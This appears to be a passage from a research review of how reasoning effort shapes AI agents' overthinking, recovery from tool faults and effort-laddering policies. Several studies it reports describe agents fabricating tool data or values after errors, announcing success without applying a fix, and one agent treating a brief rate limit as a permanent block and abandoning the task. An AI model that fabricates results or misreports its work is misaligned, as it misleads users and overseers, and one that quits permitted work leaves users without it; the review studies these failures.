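Thinking also improved the model's judgment of time. Without it, Haiku lost the most by asking for more work on a sample when too little time remained to do any. This error accounted for 0.189 of the 0.268 loss, and thinking reduced that share to 0.043. Reasoning can thus help a model recognize that time is short, though it also uses some of the remaining time. Barazandeh and colleagues detected no further improvement when they raised the effort from low to medium or high, but the slowest 1% of answers took at least 14.2 seconds at high effort, compared with 8.6 at low.

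The best effort setting can also depend on how busy the server is. In another experiment, the researchers ran the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and increased the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The processor produced three times as much text in total, but the share of answers in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An agent could therefore pass a timing test on a quiet server and fail on a busy one with the same model and effort setting.

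### Training models to reason against the clock

Some of the harm from reasoning under time pressure may come from training. Most models learn in environments that wait for them, so they don't learn to stop thinking when a delay becomes harmful. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, 2026) trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake. In the tests, the game advanced after the model generated a fixed number of tokens, from 400 at the slowest speed to 50 at the fastest.

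A version trained with the game paused lost at least 97% of its reward when the researchers raised the speed from the slowest setting to the fastest. A version trained with the game running lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on a new one. Even at the fastest speed, it matched or beat a version that acted without reasoning. Time pressure therefore does not necessarily make reasoning useless, at least for a model trained under it.

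During training, the game kept running while the model reasoned, the model saw new positions before it finished reasoning, and the game gradually sped up. On familiar Snake tasks at 200 tokens per move, training with the clock running raised the reward from 0.16 to 0.56, and showing new positions during reasoning raised it further to 0.94. Gaia2's agents, by contrast, learn of new events only between steps, so a slow agent may finish a careful plan that an event has already made obsolete.

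Developers can also combine fast and slow reasoning without retraining. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes AgileThinker, in which one process plans at length while another uses the unfinished plan to choose quick actions. In that study's games, AgileThinker did better than either kind of reasoning alone as the tasks became harder and faster. It did much worse when Schneider and colleagues built it from the model they had trained with the game paused, earning an average of 18% of the reward on unfamiliar tasks, far below the models trained with the clock running. These results come from simple games and a 4-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether training with the clock running would help a large model meet the deadlines in Gaia2.

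## Reasoning in place of acting: studies of overthinking in agents

Even in an environment that doesn't change on its own, an agent has to choose between predicting what an action would do and taking it to find out. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) named this choice the reasoning-action dilemma in *The Danger of Overthinking*. An agent with a failing software test can study the code to guess the cause, or it can run the test again and read the error. Acting takes time and fills the context window, but reasoning depends on the agent's understanding of the environment, which may be wrong.

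Cuadron and colleagues define overthinking as a tendency to "rely excessively on internal reasoning" while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. By this definition, overthinking depends on whether an agent tests its ideas rather than on how long it reasons, so even trusting a quick guess can count as overthinking.

Reasoning in place of acting matters for recovery because an agent's expectations about a tool come from its training and its earlier calls. If the tool has changed since then, more reasoning from the same expectations may never reveal the change. The agent has to call the tool and then believe the result over its own prediction.

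### How the overthinking score works

Cuadron and colleagues ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that agents fix by editing code and running tests. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each trajectory without knowing whether the fix had worked and gave it a score from 0 to 10. Three patterns lead to a high score:

- Analysis paralysis: the agent keeps planning and does very little.
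- Rogue actions: after an error, the agent issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- Premature disengagement: the agent ends the task without checking, because it is sure it has succeeded or has decided that it can't.

Four experts scored 20 of the study's roughly 4,000 trajectories by hand. Their scores correlated strongly with the judge's, but the sample was small. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge could score only the model's visible behaviour.

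The judge's instructions make the score a poor measure of recovery. In one example, an agent applies the same failed fix three times and gets the best possible score, 0, because it waits for feedback each time. But that agent ignores the feedback and would never get past a permanent fault. An agent that gives up early scores 8 to 10, however little it reasoned. The judge might well have given Gemini 3.1 Pro a high score for quitting ScrambleToolBench episodes at low reasoning effort.

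### Overthinking scores and success

Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer problems. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 points lower among the others. Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for non-reasoning models. That is a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper describes the difference as nearly threefold.

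These comparisons are between different models, so a model's weakness may explain both its overthinking and its failures. In the two model families that Cuadron and colleagues tested at several sizes, the smaller models had higher overthinking scores. Some closer comparisons show no gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B scored 2.28 against 2.31 for Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size.

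Overthinking scores are also related to failure partly because of how the scoring works. An agent that announces success without applying its fix gets a high overthinking score, and it can't pass the tests without the fix.

Repeated runs give better evidence. At low effort, o1 fixed 21.0% of the problems. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%. Both runs used the same model, effort and task, so neither weak models nor hard tasks can explain the gain. Higher overthinking scores are therefore associated with worse runs, but this doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because an agent may give up when its attempt is already failing.

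The harness can also change the overthinking score. When Cuadron and colleagues switched o1 at high effort from tool calls written as ordinary text to the model's built-in tool-calling format, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of what looked like a preference for reasoning may therefore have been difficulty with the tool format. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because the same change raised o1's score on another benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

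### Low effort scored as more overthinking

The study varied reasoning effort in one model, o1. Its overthinking score was higher at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43), so overthinking in this sense is not the same as using many reasoning tokens. o1 also fixed more problems at high effort (29.1%) than at low effort (21.0%), though the full set of runs cost $1,400 instead of $400.

The difference in overthinking is small. Cuadron and colleagues report it as 35%, but the two averages differ by 14%, and individual scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 3. If each setting had one independent run on each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. They report the difference as statistically significant, and it could be if they compared the same tasks at both effort levels. Either way, the result does not support the idea that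 lowering reasoning effort cures overthinking.

### What agents do with more effort

Newer experiments measure directly whether agents act less when they reason more. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, used a program to sort coding agents' tool calls into types such as searching, reading, editing and testing. They kept the model and harness the same and changed only the effort setting. For Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the average number of actions per run rose from 31.3 at low effort to 35.5 at medium, 39.8 at high and 54.4 at xhigh.

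Searching and reading accounted for about 13 of the 23 extra actions at xhigh. The share of runs in which the agent checked the state of its files after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%, though Sun and colleagues found that extra checking does not reliably improve results. The extra actions came before the agent finished its useful work, as the number of actions after its last edit or passing test fell by half an action.

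More effort can also make agents more ambitious. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on improving machine-learning methods. At the lowest effort level, 8.0% of their submissions changed the learning algorithm itself, and the rest adjusted things like budgets and logging. At the highest level, 64.0% changed the algorithm. The median cost of exploring a task rose from $1.69 to $34.60.

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3, which shows its full reasoning, with reasoning off and at low, high and max effort on tasks from four benchmarks covering customer service, software, office work and general tool use. They then classified what the agent was doing in its reasoning at each turn. The categories included deriving a conclusion from information it already had, retrieving information, interpreting a tool's result, verifying its work and recovering from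 a problem.

As effort rose, the share of reasoning spent on deriving conclusions fell or stayed about the same on every set of tasks. The category that grew most was verifying on software tasks, retrieving on customer-service tasks, and interpreting results on the other two benchmarks. This pattern is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the agent were simulating the environment instead of acting in it. Kimi probably still did more deriving in total, because it wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at max effort as at low.

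A larger share of visible output spent on recovery is also ambiguous, because the agent may simply have had more problems to recover from. When Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi at one effort level in several harnesses, this share differed by about 20 percentage points on the software tasks. Some of those harnesses started tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries.

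Turning reasoning on seems to have a different effect from turning it up. On the software tasks and one set of customer-service tasks, Kimi wrote about 12 times as much in visible replies and tool calls with reasoning off as at low effort. A little reasoning may save an agent from working everything out by trial and error, while a lot may lead it to investigate more things. Whether more reasoning leads to more investigation depends on the task. As effort rose above low, Kimi took more turns on software tasks, but on customer service it took about the same number and reasoned longer between turns.

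Turning reasoning on also moved Kimi's interpretation of tool results from its visible replies to its reasoning, so a judge who reads only the replies would see fewer signs that the agent had noticed a problem. This may have affected Kraishan's finding that reasoning models comment on faults less often.

### When thinking replaces a needed action

Reasoning can still lead an agent to skip an action it needs. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a system in which one small model, Qwen3-8B, plans the work and passes jobs to helpers that search the web, run code or read files. They switched the planner's thinking on and off and describe three cases in which thinking made the result worse:

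- The planner worked through a calculation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. Without thinking, it had used the code tool.
- It already believed it knew part of an answer, so it wrote a search query to confirm that belief. A neutral query without thinking found the right answer at once.
- It decided that an online document was out of reach and gave up without searching for it.

The last case is the most worrying for recovery because the agent treated a predicted failure as a real one. An agent that reasons this way after an outage won't try the service again, so it won't discover that the service is back.

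Żywot and colleagues also describe a case in which thinking helped. Without thinking, the planner called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it identified the tool as missing and found the answer with one web search. These are single examples, so they don't show how often thinking helps or hurts.

Turning on the planner's thinking raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks, including from 12.7% to 23.0% on the research questions in GAIA and from 20.0% to 55.0% on competition mathematics. On the fifth, accuracy fell by half a point, or one question. The average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, and on the mathematics problems it fell to zero. Reasoning in place of acting is often the right choice when the question contains everything needed to answer it, but it is riskier when the answer depends on the current state of the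 environment.

An agent may even invent the result of an action. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared three non-reasoning models with five reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.8% at revising a plan after an unexpected event, against 50.9% for the best non-reasoning model. But on a test of calling tools correctly, R1 and a thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 16.2%, while the non-reasoning models scored 83% to 89%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the two models making up data when live results were unavailable.

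That explanation is plausible, but a shared problem with the test or the answer format could also explain why the two models had exactly the same score and kept it when they could reflect and try again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.5% with thinking on, so not all reasoning models fail this way.

Physical movement may be another weak point. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated rooms, where they chose how far to move and turn. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 got better at describing what they saw and planning household tasks, but worse at walking to an object and turning to centre it in view.

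Peng and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning interferes with simple actions, but they did not test this. Their comparison of different models suggests the opposite, since the reasoning model o3 centred the object in 64.2% of attempts and the non-reasoning GPT-4o in only 7.5%. However, those two models differ in much more than reasoning. The comparison of the same models with reasoning on and off is better evidence of its effect, but it covers only two models.

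### Harder tasks bring more reasoning and more failure

Long reasoning often accompanies failure because hard tasks cause both. Suppose an agent uses 1,000 reasoning tokens on easy tasks and solves 80% of them, and uses 5,000 on hard tasks and solves 20%. If doubling its reasoning raised those rates to 85% and 30%, its longest runs would still be its least successful, even though the extra reasoning had helped on both kinds of task.

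Experiments that change the reasoning setting but keep the model and tasks the same avoid this problem. Badertdinov and Golubev, Zeng and colleagues, and *AI4AI-Bench* varied reasoning effort, while Żywot and colleagues and Peng and colleagues switched thinking on and off. Cuadron and colleagues varied effort only with o1, and their main claim rests on comparisons between different models. Zhou and colleagues also only observed differences between models.

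Zeng and colleagues went further and removed reasoning while the agent was working. After each stretch of reasoning, they deleted some or all of it and had Kimi choose its action based on what was left.

| Reasoning deleted | Software tasks solved | General tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the text) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

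Deleting all the reasoning clearly hurt performance on the software tasks, but deleting only the repetition and padding made little difference. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary, though there is no sign that it was harmful.

In their effort comparison, success also leveled off instead of declining. Across all the tasks, Kimi's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, and did not measurably improve at max. Of the extra tokens it used at max, 81% went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

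None of these experiments varied effort while the environment was changing. Zeng and colleagues came closest when they cut off internet access during software tasks, but they kept effort the same. The agents often kept retrying installations or looking for other ways to reach the unavailable resources when they should have concluded that the connection was gone. Cuadron and colleagues' judge would probably have given them a low overthinking score because they kept acting.

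## Raising effort only after a failure

Since most of the extra tokens that Zeng and colleagues measured at max effort changed no outcome, a developer could start every task at low effort and pay for more only when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues call this policy laddering. It has three steps:

1. Run the task at the model's lowest reasoning level.
2. Check the result with something outside the model, such as a set of tests.
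3. If the result fails the check, run the whole task again from the start at the highest level.

There are never more than two runs, and the user pays for both.

Sun and colleagues reconstructed this policy from their recorded runs instead of running it live, and used the benchmark's own grading as the check. If the low-effort run of a task had passed, they counted that run alone. If it had failed, they added the cost of the recorded top-effort run and used its result. Laddering therefore solves every task that either run solved, so it cannot score below a single top-effort run. Their finding that it matched or improved success for every model and benchmark follows from the method, and the experiment could only measure the size of the gain and its cost.

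On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 76.1% to 83.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 73.0% to 84.3% for Kimi K3. (The figures for Sol and Sonnet appear to be based on 88 of the 89 tasks, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.) The table shows how laddering changed the cost on this benchmark compared with always using the top effort level. The last column includes the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, assuming that the user does nothing else while the model writes.

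| Model | Change in API bill | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

Let p be the share of tasks that the low-effort run solves, c(low) the average cost of a low-effort run, and c(top) the average cost of a top-effort run on the tasks that low effort solves. Laddering saves money when:

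c(low) < p × c(top)

The left side is the cost that every task incurs, and the right side is the cost of the top-effort runs that laddering avoids. For DeepSeek, the 88% increase implies that an average run at low effort cost at least 88% as much as one at max, so starting low saved little. GLM-5.2's lowest reasoning level is already "high", so there is less to save. The policy did better on the other benchmarks, with median savings of 25.3% on competition mathematics, 41.5% on GPQA's science questions and 15.5% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

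### Choosing the effort in advance

Sun and colleagues also let each model choose its own effort. The model read the task description and, without attempting the task first, picked the lowest level it predicted would be enough. These choices were not consistently better than random ones. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% with either method, and its own choices cost 3.1% less.

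Environmental stress makes it even harder to choose an effort level in advance, because no one can tell from a task description that, for example, a booking system will fail at the sixth step. Laddering uses information that is available only after a run. However, it also gives the agent a second attempt and uses the grader's verdict, so its better results don't show that it is a better way to choose effort levels.

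The upper limit in this comparison is an oracle that uses all the recorded runs to pick the cheapest effort level that solved each task. Some of the oracle's advantage is luck. If a model had an even chance of solving a task at each of five levels, at least one run would succeed 97% of the time, and the oracle would pick it even though no level was better. The gap between laddering and the oracle therefore overstates how much a better way of choosing the level could gain.

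### Whether the second attempt or the extra reasoning helps

A second attempt can succeed by chance where the first failed, even at the same effort. Kimi K3 solved more Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort than at max, so much of its gain from laddering may come from having two tries.

Sun and colleagues include the right control, though on a different benchmark, DeepSWE. They paired its repeated runs in different ways, counting a task as solved if either run passed and counting the second run's cost only if the first failed. The table gives success and average cost per task. "Top" is xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, whose two levels are high and max.

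| Model | Lowest, then lowest | Lowest, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Raising the effort after a failed first run (laddering) worked better than trying again at the same low level, by 15 to 54 points for four of the models and by 5 points for GLM-5.2. Two runs at top effort succeeded most often for every model, beating laddering by 3 to 14 points, but starting low saved between 10% and 38% of the money. Laddering can beat a single top-effort run because it allows a second try, so an evaluator who compares the two without also testing two top-effort runs would give laddering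 too much credit.

These failures came from hard software tasks in a working environment. Under stress, the relative benefits of repetition and extra reasoning may be quite different. Suppose each run has an independent 20% chance of being ruined by an outage, whatever its effort level. A second run would reduce the losses to 4%, whether at the same effort or at high effort. But if a tool has been permanently renamed, a restart at low effort meets the same obstacle, and more reasoning could help. The control therefore has to be repeated for each kind of fault.

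### When the check misses the failure

Sun and colleagues assume a reliable check and acknowledge that many deployed systems lack one. In an invented example, low effort solves 60% of tasks, while top effort solves 90% of those tasks and half of the others, or 74% overall. Laddering would solve 80% with a perfect check, but only 70% if the check caught half of the failures. To match always using top effort, the check would have to catch 70% of failures, assuming it never rejected a correct result.

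Silent faults make it hard to build a check for failure. The agents that Kraishan tested often missed silently corrupted results, so an agent is a poor check on its own work. An automatic monitor that reads the agent's trajectory may do no better, because later tool calls may never return anything that contradicts the error, as *SSCBench* points out. A check needs its own access to the true data, or a rule that the wrong answer would break.

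Starting with little reasoning could also make failures harder to detect. When Kaynar and colleagues removed their agents' written reasoning, the share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% to 45.5%) but fabricated answers rose, so the agents must have less often admitted failure or returned nothing. A simple check catches those two kinds of failure most easily. Low effort may not have the same effect, but a test of laddering under faults should count how many first runs fail without any visible sign.

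Telling agents to be honest could prevent some fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission, and from 14% to 10% after network errors. It stayed about the same (38% and 40%) when a tool returned only part of the data, because agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed.

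### Restarting or continuing

Laddering also requires a task that is safe to restart. A benchmark can restore the original files before the second run, but outside a benchmark, the effects of the first run may remain. If the first run booked a flight and then failed, the airline can't withdraw its confirmation email, and the second run may book another flight.

Raising the effort partway through a run avoids the restart. The agent keeps what it has learned, such as the new names of its tools, and doesn't repeat completed steps. But it also keeps its mistakes, such as a false price, in the history that the model reads before every action. A fresh run would discard them. Results from restarts therefore don't show whether a mid-run increase works.

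In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested changing effort within a run. They trained a small model, called a router, to read the history before each step and choose low, medium or high effort for the agent, gpt-oss-20b. To create training data, they took successful high-effort runs and retried each step three times at each effort level. They labelled each step with the lowest level that reliably produced the same action.

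On the retail tasks in τ-bench, the agent succeeded in 35.0% of cases at low effort, 54.8% at high effort and 43.5% with a level picked at random at each step. With the router, it matched the 54.8% success rate of high effort while using 35% fewer reasoning tokens. Further training, which rewarded success and penalized effort, raised the rate to 58.5% with 53% fewer tokens. Choosing effort at each step can evidently work, but it seems to need training, since the agent succeeded in only 40.0% of cases when Yang and colleagues simply prompted GPT-5 to act as the router.

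The tests did not inject faults, and the first stage of training used only steps from successful runs, so the router had little chance to learn to recognize a broken tool. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Slow*, take a similar approach but train the agent itself to choose among four depths of thinking at each step. No published test seems to raise effort mid-run after an injected fault. A direct test would save the state of a low-effort run just after the fault, then compare continuing from that state with restarting, each at low and high effort.

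### Giving advice after a failure

A developer could also respond to a failure by telling the agent what to do next. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested this on GitLab, a service that software teams use to store code and track issues. The agent had to read some files, create exactly one issue, write a report, verify both and return a short summary. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, so the task tested whether the agent could carry out the steps and required little reasoning about content.

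When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, the harness could give it one more turn. Half of the matched runs used a neutral message saying the agent could keep or revise its response. The other half used advice that listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any stayed blocked. Compared with the neutral message, the advice changed the success rate by −8.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.0 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.1 for GPT-4.1. The last two results are inconclusive because some runs are missing.

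In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the neutral message. In all 20, GitLab had temporarily limited the agent's requests, for either one or five seconds. The agent still had six tools, but it called none of them and reported that the task was incomplete. The instruction about blocked steps may have led it to treat a short delay as a permanent obstacle, though Gupta couldn't isolate which part of the message was responsible. The nine tasks are variants of only three incidents, so the result may not apply to other tasks.

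In a separate experiment, a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also did worse with advice in 17 matched pairs and better in none. All 17 declines came after a burst of server errors.

An extra turn can help by itself, so the neutral message is needed here for the same reason as the repeated low-effort run in Sun and colleagues' control. In an earlier experiment with rate limits, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 46 of 48 runs when it could get an extra turn with the neutral message, and it did equally well when the harness just repeated the failed call. Simple retry code may therefore work as well as advice or extra reasoning for faults that clear within seconds.

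Gupta later tested a revised policy that also gave the agent the harness's information about its earlier calls, such as whether a request had gone through. With this policy, GPT-4o mini produced 82 correct final states out of 96, compared with 72 with a neutral message. The gain was again about 10 percentage points on six new but related tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 already completed every recoverable case, so neither the policy nor higher effort after a failure could have improved their scores. Gupta did not match reasoning settings across the models, so the results can't show whether the strong models recovered because they reasoned more.

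### Training on failures

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recover from errors instead of prompting it when it failed. They replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 were errors. They sorted these errors into eight groups and injected similar ones into 557 simulated environments. Nine models then attempted tasks in these environments, and an analyzer model compared successful and failed runs of the same task to extract 1,170 recovery rules.

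The researchers used the rules to train Qwen3-8B. They returned to the first wrong step of a failed run, showed the model the relevant rule and let it continue. If it then completed the task, they kept the continuation as a training example but removed the rule, so the model had to learn to recover without the hint. In other examples, the model restarted the whole task or received a correction from a simulated user. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, adding faults to some of the practice runs.

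The average score across five tool-use benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 58.6. The table shows the AgentNoiseBench results, first for the original Qwen3-8B and then for the trained model.

| Benchmark and noise | Clean | Noisy | Absolute drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tool | 26.2%, 62.1% | 14.1%, 38.4% | 12.1, 23.7 | 54%, 62% |
| τ²-bench, user | 26.2%, 62.1% | 26.2%, 53.4% | 0.0, 8.7 | 100%, 86% |
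| VitaBench, tool | 11.4%, 17.5% | 3.3%, 9.4% | 8.1, 8.1 | 29%, 54% |
| VitaBench, user | 11.4%, 17.5% | 5.5%, 15.2% | 5.9, 2.3 | 48%, 87% |

Training raised every noisy score, often by a lot. Whether it also made the model more robust depends on the measure, as it did with thinking. The trained model loses more points than the original on τ²-bench but keeps a larger share of its score in three of the four rows. The clean scores match those from the main tool-use tests, so the clean and noisy scores may not cover the same tasks.

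Dong and colleagues also tested Reflexion, which has the model write a critique of its failed attempt and read it before trying again. This is close to adding reasoning after a failure without new training. Reflexion raised the overall AgentNoiseBench score only from 12.3 to 13.7. The researchers suggest that a model critiquing its own failure has no evidence against a tool result that looks valid but is wrong.

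Dong and colleagues' main comparisons start from the same model but do not control how long it reasons. If training taught the model to reason longer after an error, part of the improvement could come from the added effort. They could test this by comparing the two models at similar numbers of reasoning tokens. When they removed each kind of training example in turn, the score fell most without the examples that continue from a wrong step (from 45.9 to 41.3 on τ²-bench). This suggests that practice at recovering matters, but it doesn't show whether the model reasons more when it recovers.

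### Dividing a limited budget

In laddering, an outside rule decides when to raise effort. An agent that managed its own effort would have to judge which problems deserve more of it, and *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) finds that current models do this poorly. The benchmark gave models six problems at once in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for all six. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit, measured in output tokens or, for agents with tools, in actions.

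The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budgets, five times each, and used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. This division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. It should nearly always win because it uses success rates the model could not have known, so an equal split is a more informative comparison. With the larger budget and no tools, giving each problem a sixth of the tokens beat the divisions chosen by three of the six models.

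Even that comparison favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded run succeeded within its share of the budget, while the model working on all six problems had only one chance. The gap therefore reflects luck as well as poor allocation, much as it does with Sun and colleagues' oracle.

The trajectories give more direct evidence of poor allocation. Wang and colleagues examined problems that the model missed but that the ideal division would have given part of the budget. With the small budget, the model had most often used its budget on other problems, while with the larger one it had more often stopped after partial progress. Five of the six models did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its strategy sensibly in response to new evidence and the remaining budget more than half the time.

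With three models using tools under the small budget, at least one fixed schedule beat the model's own average in six of nine comparisons, but no schedule was best in all three subjects. The problems also contained no faults. If a tool broke, the agent would also have to judge whether more effort could complete the task or would only use up the budget for the others.
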